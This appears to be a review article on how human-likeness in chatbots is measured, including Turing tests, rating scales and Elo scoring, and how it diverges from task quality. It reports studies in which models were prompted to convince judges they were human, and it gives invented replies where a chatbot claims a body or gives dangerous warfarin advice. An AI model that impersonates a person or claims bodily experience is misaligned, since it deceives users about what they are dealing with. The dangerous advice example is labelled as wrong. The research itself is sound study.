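# Human-likeness as an evaluation target for conversational models: how it is scored and how it can diverge from task quality

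## What human-likeness means and how it differs from task quality

A conversational model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies to people in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. Most tests of these models measure whether they did their job, such as giving the right answer or rebooking the right flight. Others measure human-likeness, which is how much a reply or a whole conversation seems to come from a person. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built scales for human-likeness, trained models to score higher on it, and reported it alongside measures of competence.

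Human-likeness is how much a reply or conversation seems to come from a person. It describes the judge's perception, not what the system is or feels. A real person can score badly on it, as a pharmacist who writes in stiff, complete sentences may well seem like a machine to a reader. Task quality is how well the model did what it was meant to do, such as giving a correct answer, finishing a task or following an instruction. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

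### Four replies to one question

Someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen too. It generally isn't, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Doctors usually suggest paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. Here are four invented replies, two of which are wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong, and dangerous |
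|---|---|---|
| Sounds like a person | "ugh, sorry about your head. don't take ibuprofen with warfarin though, it can make you bleed. paracetamol's usually ok but check with your pharmacist" | "yeah that's fine, I've had both together loads of times. hope your head feels better soon" |
| Sounds like a machine | "Do not combine ibuprofen with warfarin. The combination increases the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is the usual alternative. Consult a pharmacist before use." | "Ibuprofen and warfarin have no known interaction. Standard doses of both are safe in combination." |

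A reader can score human-likeness by comparing the rows, without knowing anything about medicine. Scoring task quality means comparing the columns, which a pharmacist could do while ignoring the tone. If an evaluator gives one point for each quality and averages them, the friendly reply that could put someone in hospital gets the same score as the stiff reply that is correct.

### The models and how researchers train and test them

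Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, and run or retrain it on their own machines. A proprietary model, such as Claude or Gemini, is available only through its maker's service. Many papers call open-weight models "open-source", though some are less open than that term implies. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) points out that many developers who call a model open release only the weights and keep the training data to themselves.

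Preference training is one way to train a model further after it has learned to predict text. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, mark one of each pair as preferred, and adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. Researchers working on human-likeness usually use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs instead of first building a separate model to score replies.

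Preference training does not dictate which quality is preferred. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used it to make seven open-weight models sound more human. They invented 1,800 patients and gave each a persona prompt, an instruction telling the model to act as a particular kind of person, in that person's style. Each prompt included a biography, a medical condition and a reason for visiting the clinic. Language models generated seven dialogues per patient, and GPT-5 scored every dialogue for human-likeness as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The seven models were then trained on 7,175 pairs of dialogues in which the more human-like one was preferred.

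### Identity, degree and behaviour

In an identity judgement, the judge must decide whether a speaker is a person or a machine, as in a Turing test. *Stephanie2* (2026), a paper on a chatbot for social conversation, uses a slightly looser version. Readers of a dialogue say which of the two speakers is the AI or answer "unclear", and the chatbot passes unless they identify it correctly.

A degree judgement is a rating or comparison of how human something sounds, and the judge may know all along that it is a machine. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, annotators rate responses from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like), with 3 for no clear leaning. Hasan and colleagues had people chat with two bots side by side and say which felt more human. The winner had only to sound more human than the other bot, so the result does not show that anyone would have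 mistaken it for a person. The same limit applies to *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), where voters, most of them high-school students, picked a retrained version of Llama 3 8B as more human-like than the official version 89.6% of the time.

A paper's label for an evaluation does not always show which judgement the annotators made. *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for testing task-oriented dialogue systems, includes what it calls a Human Turing Test, but its annotators chose which of two dialogues appeared more natural, which is a degree judgement.

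Researchers can also score human-likeness by counting behaviours instead of asking people for their impressions. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, listed 14 behaviours, including showing empathy, claiming to have feelings or a body, and saying "I", and used LLM judges to detect nearly all of them in conversations. (The warfarin reply that has "had both together loads of times" would count as claiming a body.) They then compared the counts with people's impressions by having 1,101 participants talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, under instructions that made the behaviours either frequent or rare. On a four-question survey of how human the model seemed, the version with frequent behaviours averaged 4 out of 5 and the other version 3.25. So the counts track impressions, at least when the gap in behaviour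 is this wide. Since both groups talked to the same model, the experiment also shows that a human-likeness score applies to a model together with its instructions.

Still, a model can display more of the behaviours counted as human-like while seeming less like a person. In *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*, Kim, Bowler and Gatys tested four proprietary models in March and April 2026 against their own list of 14 behaviours, which include refusing a request, admitting limitations and resisting personification. A reply that reminds the user it comes from a program adds to the count, but would presumably make a judge less likely to think a person wrote it.

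### Why some developers want human-likeness and others do not

For some products, seeming like a person is the main requirement. These include companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, and role-play, in which the model plays a character. Hasan and colleagues also list communication training and practice patients. A medical student rehearsing how to break bad news learns little from a simulated patient that doesn't talk like a real one.

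Developers also want human-likeness in a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation so that they can test another system without recruiting people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the simulator does not behave like real users, the test's conclusions may not hold for them.

Human-likeness and task quality are harder to separate in voice calls. Companies use voice models to call people for sales, recruitment or market research, and a natural manner helps those calls achieve their purpose. *VoiceAgentEval* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores such calls on how well the model follows the required steps and, separately, on general conversational ability. But the conversational score covers safety and the handling of made-up facts as well as naturalness and emotional richness, so it partly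 measures task quality.

The maker of a general assistant has reasons to be wary of human-likeness. Ibrahim and colleagues warn mainly that users who treat a model as human-like may overestimate its abilities, share private information with it, or become open to undue influence. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate 1,077 replies, and the raters found claims of feelings, of being a person or of a relationship with the user less appropriate from a model than the same words from a human. Replies with such claims also tended to get lower ratings for helpfulness, while replies that showed empathy or agreement tended to get higher ones. The raters all worked at one American technology company, so this is weak evidence about users in general, but it suggests that a maker could want a model to be warm without wanting it to pretend to be a person.

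Developers cannot remove human-likeness entirely. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of simulated conversations with chatbots, notes that any system that interacts with people in language will always show some companion-like behaviour.

### Finishing the task and meeting the minimum

The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the model completed the task, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations, each with an opening request and two follow-ups that required looking things up with software tools. An LLM judge counted a request as a success only if the outcome fully met the user's need. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 69.6% of individual requests but on all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations.

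Gholami and colleagues also had the judge grade the quality of each conversation on aspects such as consistency, relevance and economy. The models' quality ranking barely resembled their success ranking (a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order). GPT-5.4-mini ranked first for quality and second from last for success, even though correctness made up 30% of the quality grade. It made few tool calls and wrote coherent answers, which earned marks even when the answers weren't what the user had asked for. These results suggest that competence can't be safely inferred from how well a conversation reads, although none of the grades measured human-likeness.

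A qualification rate is the share of replies or conversations that meet a fixed list of minimum requirements. Papers use different names for it. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (Meituan LongCat Interaction Team, 2025) reports an "availability rate" for customer-service models, which is the share of answers that scored at least 2 on a scale from −1 to 3, and scores human-likeness separately. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies assistants that offer help without being asked, uses the term "acceptability". Its annotators accepted 63.08% of responses from five proprietary models and 47.55% from five open-weight ones, although the best open-weight model beat two of the proprietary models. Gul and colleagues call qualifying conversations "valid", while *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for voice agents, says that they "pass". "Pass"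 needs the most care, because in *Stephanie2* it means only that a reader failed to spot the AI.

Minimum requirements can be looser or stricter than completing the user's task, and they differ between studies, so two qualification rates are comparable only if they use the same requirements. The annotators in *HALO* could accept a response in which the assistant did nothing, if that was the right choice. Bogavelli and colleagues require more than task completion. A call passes for accuracy only if the agent makes exactly the right changes in the database, stays faithful to policy and facts, and speaks details such as confirmation codes correctly. An agent that rebooks the right flight but reads out the wrong code therefore fails, even though it completed the task. Gul and colleagues include human-likeness itself among the requirements, since at least one of three programs that try to tell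 people's messages from a model's must mistake a valid conversation for human-written.

If a reply to the warfarin question only has to be on topic, polite and in the user's language, all four replies qualify. The qualification rate is then 100%, while the task success rate is 50%. If a reply must also contain no dangerous advice, the qualification rate falls to 50% as well.

An evaluator can go further and turn that requirement into a validity gate, which gives a conversation no credit if it contains a disqualifying failure. Gul and colleagues use one to train their simulator. They add the rewards for naturalness and for sticking to the task, then multiply the sum by a basic quality check that is either 1 or 0. A conversation in which the simulator copies out its instructions or slips into the assistant's role gets a reward of zero, however natural the rest sounds. With a gate for dangerous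 advice, the chatbot that claimed to have "had both together loads of times" would get no credit for sounding human.

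## How people are asked to judge human-likeness

Before an evaluator can gate a human-likeness score, somebody has to produce one, and most researchers start by asking people. They use five formats.

| Format | What the judge sees | What the judge answers | Resulting number | What to read it against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live two-party test | One chat partner, either a person or a machine | Person or machine? | Pass rate: share of games in which judges call the machine human | 50%, and the pass rate of real people |
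| Live three-party test | Two chats at once, one with a person and one with a machine | Which is the person? | Win rate: share of games in which judges pick the machine | 50% |
| Finished transcript | A conversation that somebody else had | Person or machine? | Pass rate | 50%, and the pass rate of real people in the transcripts |
| Side-by-side choice | Two replies or two chatbots | Which is more human? | Win rate, or a rating worked out from many choices | 50%, or people's rating if their replies are in the pool |
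| Rating scale | One reply or conversation | How human is it, from 1 to 5? | Average rating | No chance level, only the average for another system or for people |

### One chat partner

In a live two-party test, the judge exchanges messages with an unknown partner for a few minutes and then says whether the partner was a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a controlled version with 500 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each played one five-minute game. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. They called real people human only 67% of the time.

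These results are now dated, as are those of two tests from 2023. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a test on a public website in which GPT-4, with its best prompt, was judged human in 50% of games and human players in 66%. *Human or Not?* (2023) turned the test into a game with more than 1.5 million players, who guessed correctly 60% of the time when their partner was a bot and 73% when it was a person. Some players pretended to be bots, which presumably lowered the 73% figure.

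Researchers haven't always agreed on what pass rate is high enough. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and some later writers turned this into a pass mark of 30%. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figure was a prediction and not part of the test. Jones and Bergen use 50%, the rate at which judges do no better than chance.

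Even 50% can mislead in a two-party test, because it only marks chance if judges don't lean towards one answer. A judge who calls everybody human gives every machine a pass rate of 100%, however bad the machine is. The remedy is to look at judgements of people and machines together. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this with two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of machines that judges call machines, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of people that they call machines. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity called *d′*:

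$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If judges label people and machines as "machine" equally often, *d′* is 0, which means the judges can't tell the two apart.

In the 2024 test, judges called GPT-4 a machine 46% of the time and called real people machines 33% of the time, which gives a *d′* of about 0.34. The gap between GPT-4's pass rate and people's was statistically significant, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Judges could distinguish GPT-4 from a human, though not well. The human judges in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) did much better with responses from GPT-4 and from people, scoring a *d′* of 1.36 on one task and 1.10 on another, with no systematic lean toward either answer.

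### A person and a machine at once

Turing's original design addresses judges' tendency to favor one verdict by showing each judge a person and a machine together, so the judge can't call both human. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of with an idea of how people write. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the fullest version so far, with 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers.

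Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, the person the judge questions. The judge chatted with a human witness and a machine witness side by side on a split screen, sending the first message in both chats. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the machine's replies arrived after a short delay that depended on message length. After at most five minutes, the judge said which witness was the person, how sure they were, and why. The two groups completed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

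The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, Llama-3.1-405B (an open-weight model from 2024), GPT-4o and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played under two prompts, basic and persona, while GPT-4o played only under the basic one. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human. It also supplied the game's instructions, recent news, and local facts such as the pay for the study or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt also told the model to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

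| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific workers | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This criterion would be weak on its own, since a model could meet it because judges weren't paying attention or because there were too few games. ELIZA provides a check, since judges in both groups picked it as the human significantly less than half the time and so could spot a bad imitation. GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed with the persona. With the basic prompt, they failed among the undergraduates, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly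 better than ELIZA in either group.

GPT-4.5's 73% is the share of games in which a judge picked it as the human over a real person who was trying to seem human in the next window. It won 185 of its 254 games, and the person won 69. In a two-party test, a score of 73% would mean roughly that 73% of people thought the machine was human, and the real people in the same test might have scored higher still.

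A machine can seem more human than real people do. Jones and Bergen attribute this to the judge comparing each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, which a real person may fit badly. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

A critic could call GPT-4.5's 73% a failure, because the test is whether judges can tell a model from a person, and reversing every verdict would identify GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that some humans would also regularly beat others at this game. That's true of individuals, but the average human witness would win exactly half of all games against other humans. Llama's 56% is therefore better evidence that judges can't distinguish a machine from a person. GPT-4.5's 73% shows that the right prompt can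 make a model fit judges' expectations better than an average person does.

To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and games that always ran for 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%.

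Of the two prompts, the basic one is more relevant to ordinary chatbots, but it also asked the model to pass as human. No witness in the study behaved like an assistant with default settings, which would often admit to being an AI. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

### Reading somebody else's conversation

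Live tests need people to be online at the same time, so it's cheaper to save the conversations and show them to judges later. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), for example, showed Prolific workers full transcripts and asked whether the user in each was a human or a bot, with "unsure" as a third option. One transcript came from an obvious bot. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to mark it as a bot or didn't finish the study, which removed four of the 20 workers. Transcript studies need checks like this because a judge who skims can be hard to distinguish from one who was fooled. Judges can also assess recorded speech. In *Human or Machine?*, annotators rated each dialogue and then gave a verdict on the speaker's identity.

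People seem to judge human-likeness less accurately when they read a transcript and can't ask follow-up questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from the 2023 public test and gave 50 of them to each of 109 students. The original judges had classified 64.8% of these games correctly. The students classified 48.6% correctly, slightly below chance. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, and the actual humans only 58% of the time. The students came from a different population than the original judges, so the loss of live questioning may not explain the whole drop. But they were about as good as the original judges at recognising ELIZA and real people, and did worse mainly on the GPT models.

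Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, used transcripts to find out what happens in long conversations. They gave each model 100 turns of a real person's chat history and told it to write as that person. The model then chatted with another human, and judges read the result next to a conversation between two humans on the same topic and said which of the two involved a machine. If *K* judges look at each of *N* such pairs, and *C<sub>i</sub>* of them correctly identify the machine in pair *i*, the pass rate is:

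$$\text{Pass rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{K}$$

This is the average share of judges who got it wrong. Since each pair contains one person and one machine, the chance level is 50%, as in a three-party test. Wu and colleagues had 236 volunteer judges, who produced these pass rates for models that are now two years old or more:

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
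| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

For the 110-turn figures in the right-hand column, the model first wrote 100 turns of imaginary conversation between its character and another human, one topic after another. It then had ten turns with a real human, and the judges read only those ten. The figures therefore show how far a model drifts after reading a long stretch of its own writing. By the end, Qwen's messages were about 14 words longer than the real person's in chats where the two sides took strict turns. A model might drift less in a long conversation with a real person. The fall between 3 and 10 turns doesn't have this problem, and it is already large.

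### Choosing the more human of two

In a side-by-side choice, the judge compares two replies or chatbots and picks the one that seems more human. Sometimes one of the two candidates is human. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed 100 university students a question with two answers, one from a real user of a discussion platform and one from a model, and asked which looked more like a real user's work. The students also chose separately which answer they would rather like or endorse. More often, both candidates are machines. Hasan and colleagues had participants exchange at least two turns with each of two chatbots and then choose from "certainly A", "likely A", "tie", "likely B" and "certainly B".

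The simplest summary is the win rate. With ties counted as half a win, which is the usual convention, it is:

$$\text{Win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Studies differ in how they treat ties. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which compares models that simulate judges' questions in court, reports one win rate that gives no credit for ties and another that gives partial credit. If a model wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, its win rate is 40% by the first method and 50% by the second, assuming each tie counts as half a win.

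Win rates have another weakness, which is that a bot can get a high one by meeting weak opponents. Ratings correct for this. The Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant *i* a positive strength *s<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that the probability of *A* beating *B* is *A*'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same idea on a different scale. If *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are the ratings, the expected score of *A* is:

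$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The two formulas agree if each strength equals 10 to the power of *R*/400. Suppose bot A is rated 1,100 and bot B is rated 1,000. The 100-point gap makes the exponent −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so bot A's chance of seeming more human is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point gap would make it 76%. The chance depends only on the gap, so ratings of 1,600 and 1,500 would also give 64%.

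Classic Elo updates the ratings after every comparison:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

*S<sub>A</sub>* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and *K* sets how fast ratings change. (This *K* is unrelated to the number of judges in X-Turing.) *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) starts every conversation at a rating of 1,000 and uses a *K* of 32. With that *K*, bot A would gain about 12 points for beating bot B, as expected, and lose about 20 for losing to it.

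Because each Elo update depends on the current ratings, the same choices give different final ratings in a different order. Hasan and colleagues therefore shuffled their 326 comparisons 500 times and averaged the results. Their best model, a retrained Qwen2.5-14B, scored 1,557 with a win rate of 61.8%. *StayStill* (2026), which evaluates computer animations, instead fits all the choices at once. It keeps the Elo constants but finds the most likely ratings directly, then repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the participants to estimate the uncertainty in the ratings.

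To compare a bot's rating with a person's, researchers have to include human replies among those being judged. *HEART* (2026) did this for emotional support. Annotators chose between replies from models and from people, and a Bradley–Terry model put both on one scale. However, annotators were asked which reply was more supportive, not which was more human.

The three-party test already has a human in every comparison, so its win rates convert directly to ratings. GPT-4.5's 73% puts it about 173 points above the average human witness it faced. Its 36% with the basic prompt puts it 100 points below, so the persona added about 270 points. These ratings assume that a contestant has the same strength with every judge, but Llama with the persona would be about 105 points above the human witnesses for Prolific workers and about 32 below them for undergraduates.

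### Rating scales

With a rating scale, the judge gives a number to a single reply or conversation. The most established scale is the Godspeed anthropomorphism survey, which Bartneck and colleagues designed for robots in 2009. It has five items, but Ibrahim and colleagues dropped one because it applies only to something with a body. Their participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on the other four. The table gives the average ratings for the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show human-like behaviours often and the other rarely.

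| Item (1 to 5) | Frequent behaviours | Rare behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Fake to natural | 4.20 | 3.71 |
| Machine-like to human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious to conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Average of all four | 4.00 | 3.25 |

This scale has no chance level. A 3 means "neither", but it isn't what an average person would score, and nobody in this experiment rated a conversation with a real human. A score is therefore useful only when compared with another score. In a separate check, Ibrahim and colleagues had crowdworkers rate both sides of 290 conversations between two models. The model playing the user averaged 4.46 and the models playing the assistant averaged 3.47. The difference is clear, but without ratings of real users we can't know whether a person would score higher than 4.46.

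The third item is also a slightly awkward fit. A user may think a chatbot sounds exactly like a person and still rate it "completely unconscious" because they know it is a program. The survey average therefore mixes how human the chatbot seems with what the user believes about machines.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used an indirect measure. Participants described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and software estimated whether the wording fitted a person or a thing, based on how easily a pronoun like "she" could replace the mention of the bot. In the median description, the human reading was about four times as likely as the non-human one for the version with frequent behaviours, and three times as likely for the other version. This result agrees with the survey, and participants would find it harder to adjust their answers on this measure because they don't know their wording is being scored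 this way.

### What moves the number when the model stays the same

The wording of a question can strongly affect ratings, as in the Godspeed results. After the same conversations with the restrained version of Gemini, the same people rated it well on the natural side of "fake to natural" (3.71) but almost exactly in the middle of "machine-like to human-like" (3.01). The gap between the two versions also depended on the item, at 0.49 on the first and 0.98 on the second.

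Answer options have a similar effect. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, let judges answer "undecided" and asked for a verdict several times during each game. Judges were undecided in 24% of all verdicts but only 8% of final ones. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. If those three judges had been forced to choose, accuracy would have been between 47% and 56%. The model met the researchers' preset criterion for passing, but with so few games, judges with a modest ability to spot machines could easily get results that look like guessing.

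The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In the 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4 with dozens of prompts, and its pass rate ranged from 6% (in only 18 games) to 50%. The 50% figure therefore describes GPT-4 with one prompt, not GPT-4 in general. ELIZA, at 22%, beat several of the GPT-4 versions. Small changes also seemed to help. One prompt reached 35% when it asked for few spelling and grammar mistakes and 50% when it asked for some. The same prompt got 30% with a lower temperature, which makes the model's word choice less random, though other prompts didn't show the same pattern.

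The evidence on conversation length is mixed. X-Turing's pass rates fell steeply as conversations grew longer, but in the 15-minute replication of the three-party test, both persona-prompted models still won more than half their games. Llama's win rate fell from 65% among Prolific workers at five minutes to 56% at fifteen, but a drop of that size could be due to chance. In an older study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges got only very slightly better at recognising humans in longer conversations. The students in Rathi and colleagues' study were less accurate on longer transcripts, probably because the original judges had ended a game early when something gave the witness away.

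Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. X-Turing's models had to sound like a particular person, and judges saw them next to that person talking to the same partner. In the three-party test, the model only had to sound like a plausible young person, which is easier to keep up for 15 minutes, and judges had no original to compare it with. X-Turing's older models and the problem with its imaginary turns may also have contributed.

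Studies disagree on whether people who know a lot about AI are better judges. They were in the 2023 test, and X-Turing's judges were more accurate if they reported experience with AI. But in 2024 Jones and Bergen found no benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often, and there was none in the three-party test either, at five or fifteen minutes. Practice at the game itself may be more useful than general familiarity with chatbots. Judges in the 2023 test improved as they played more games, and Rathi and colleagues' students got better over their 50 transcripts without anyone telling them whether they were right.

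Who the judges are can make a big difference. Undergraduates picked Llama with the persona over a real person 45% of the time and Prolific workers did so 65% of the time, so the model did worse than a human with one group and better with the other. Jones and Bergen think the students may have had more in common with the people they were questioning, and could ask about campus lunch spots, for instance. But the students were also more accurate with nearly every type of question, so having more in common probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

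In two-party tests, the result also depends on how many of the partners are machines. Judges who expect mostly bots will say "bot" more often, which lowers the pass rate of both people and machines. The 2023 website often had too few humans online, so some players met several AIs in a row and told the researchers they had come to expect another. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games because the judge's last three partners had all been machines. Even in the remaining games, only 17% of the partners were human. One GPT-4 prompt had a pass rate of 43% in players' first games and 31% overall. Players may have learned its habits or become more suspicious of everybody. Real people's pass rate didn't fall after the first game (63% in first games and 66% overall), so learning looks like the better explanation for that prompt.

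## What judges take as signs of a person

Jones and Bergen asked the judges in their Turing tests to explain their verdicts. Most explanations were about how the witness wrote or behaved, and few were about what it knew. Other researchers have checked whether such signs distinguish people from machines and found that some don't.

### The reasons judges give

In the 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen sorted the 709 explanations that judges gave in the first 2,000 games. Linguistic style, which includes spelling, tone and wordiness, made up 35%, and social and emotional traits, such as humour or a bland personality, made up 27%. The 2024 test gave similar results, with 43% for style, 24% for social and emotional traits, and 10% for knowledge and reasoning. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper on the three-party test, Jones and Bergen (2025) again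 found that style was the most common category, at 27%. Conversational flow, which covers complaints such as a witness who kept avoiding questions, was second at 23%.

These percentages are rough. In 2024, two people sorted the explanations, and for games they both labelled, only about half of one person's labels matched the other's. GPT-4o sorted the explanations from the three-party test. Many judges in that test wrote that they could "just tell", so the reasons people write down may not be the ones that led to their decisions.

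Judges also rarely asked questions that would show what a witness knew. In the three-party test, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer expect knowledge to separate humans from machines. When judges did mention knowledge, they were often right, and verdicts that a witness was human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate.

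In the 2023 test, the same sign could count for or against a witness. Judges accused models of being too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and of having grammar that was too good or mistakes that looked fake. They often cited slang and abbreviations as proof that a model was human, but rarely did so for real people, who more often convinced them with a plausible life story. It seems a model could pass as human by adopting a casual style that real people didn't need.

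Performing badly could also make a chatbot seem human. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, won some games because judges found it too rude or sarcastic for an AI. In 2023, some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current model.

### Whether the signs are reliable

A sign helps judges only if it differs between people and machines and they know which of the two it indicates. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* found that judges often get the second part wrong.

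The 2022 paper reports that judges took grammatical problems, rare word pairs and long words as signs of AI, though in its data all three were signs of a human writer. In three further experiments, text that exploited these mistaken beliefs seemed more human to judges than people's own writing. The texts were short self-descriptions, such as dating and host profiles, and the finding concerns GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now very old models.

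Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with GPT-4 in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*. Prolific workers wrote advice to a friend with relationship problems, and GPT-4 received the same instructions. The study also told some of the human writers that readers would guess whether a person or an AI had written the text, and that their goal was to come across as human. Other participants rated each text from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human).

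In three experiments, the extra instruction raised GPT-4's average rating by 36% to 41% but changed the human writers' ratings by less than 3% either way. People still rated slightly higher, but readers found the two much harder to tell apart. The writers earned a flat fee, apparently with no bonus for convincing anyone, so stronger incentives might have helped them. The result suggests that just asking people to seem human isn't enough to raise their ratings, but it doesn't rule out Jones and Bergen's idea that their human witnesses would have done better with a specific character to play.

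Kleinberg and colleagues also measured how informative two signs were and how closely readers' ratings followed them. The more informative a sign is, the more often someone using it alone could tell a randomly chosen human text from a randomly chosen GPT-4 text. Blind guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Sign of a human writer | Correct guesses from this sign alone | Strength of link with readers' ratings (0 to 1) |
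|---|---|---|
| More spelling mistakes, ordinary instructions | 69% | 0.19 |
| More spelling mistakes, told to seem human | 73% | 0.07 |
| More common words, ordinary instructions | 96% | 0.56 |
| More common words, told to seem human | 92% | 0.27 |

Readers barely used spelling, although people made about six times as many mistakes as GPT-4. They made some use of vocabulary, but could have identified nearly every author if they had relied on it fully. This contrasts oddly with the 2024 Turing test, where spelling and grammar errors were among the top reasons for calling a witness human. Perhaps people notice typos more in a chat, or cite them as a reason more often than they rely on them.

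Rare wording pointed to a human in the 2022 paper and to a machine here. The kind of text was different, but the models had also changed. A sign that works for one generation of models may mislead judges about the next. Signs can also change with the prompt. When told to seem human, GPT-4 replaced "dear friend" with "hey", used more common words and added expressions like "lol", but it didn't add spelling mistakes.

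In a fourth experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o to show empathy in half of its texts. Readers rated those texts as more empathetic but less human than the rest, with average humanness ratings of 2.62 and 3.02 respectively.

### What gives voice systems away

In a spoken conversation, judges can also hear how something is said. *Human or Machine?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes a Turing test of nine systems that listen to speech and answer in speech. Twenty-eight people from ten countries and regions recorded conversations with them in English or Chinese, most of them lasting 20 to 60 seconds.

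The systems tended to say they were assistants, so the researchers tried three ways to prevent this. The speaker opened with a personal opinion, gave the system a role such as the speaker's mother, or gave it a role and also asked it to sound human. The speaker used the same opening lines with every system. The researchers excluded conversations in which a system still revealed what it was.

A separate group of 397 people then played an online game in which they listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was a person. By mid-September 2025 they had made 2,968 judgements. The recordings also included conversations between two people, and scripted conversations read out by text-to-speech software. Some of those scripts were lightly edited versions of real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the others.

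| Second speaker | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| Nari (scripted text-to-speech) | 38% | not tested |
| Spark (scripted text-to-speech) | 26% | 37% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
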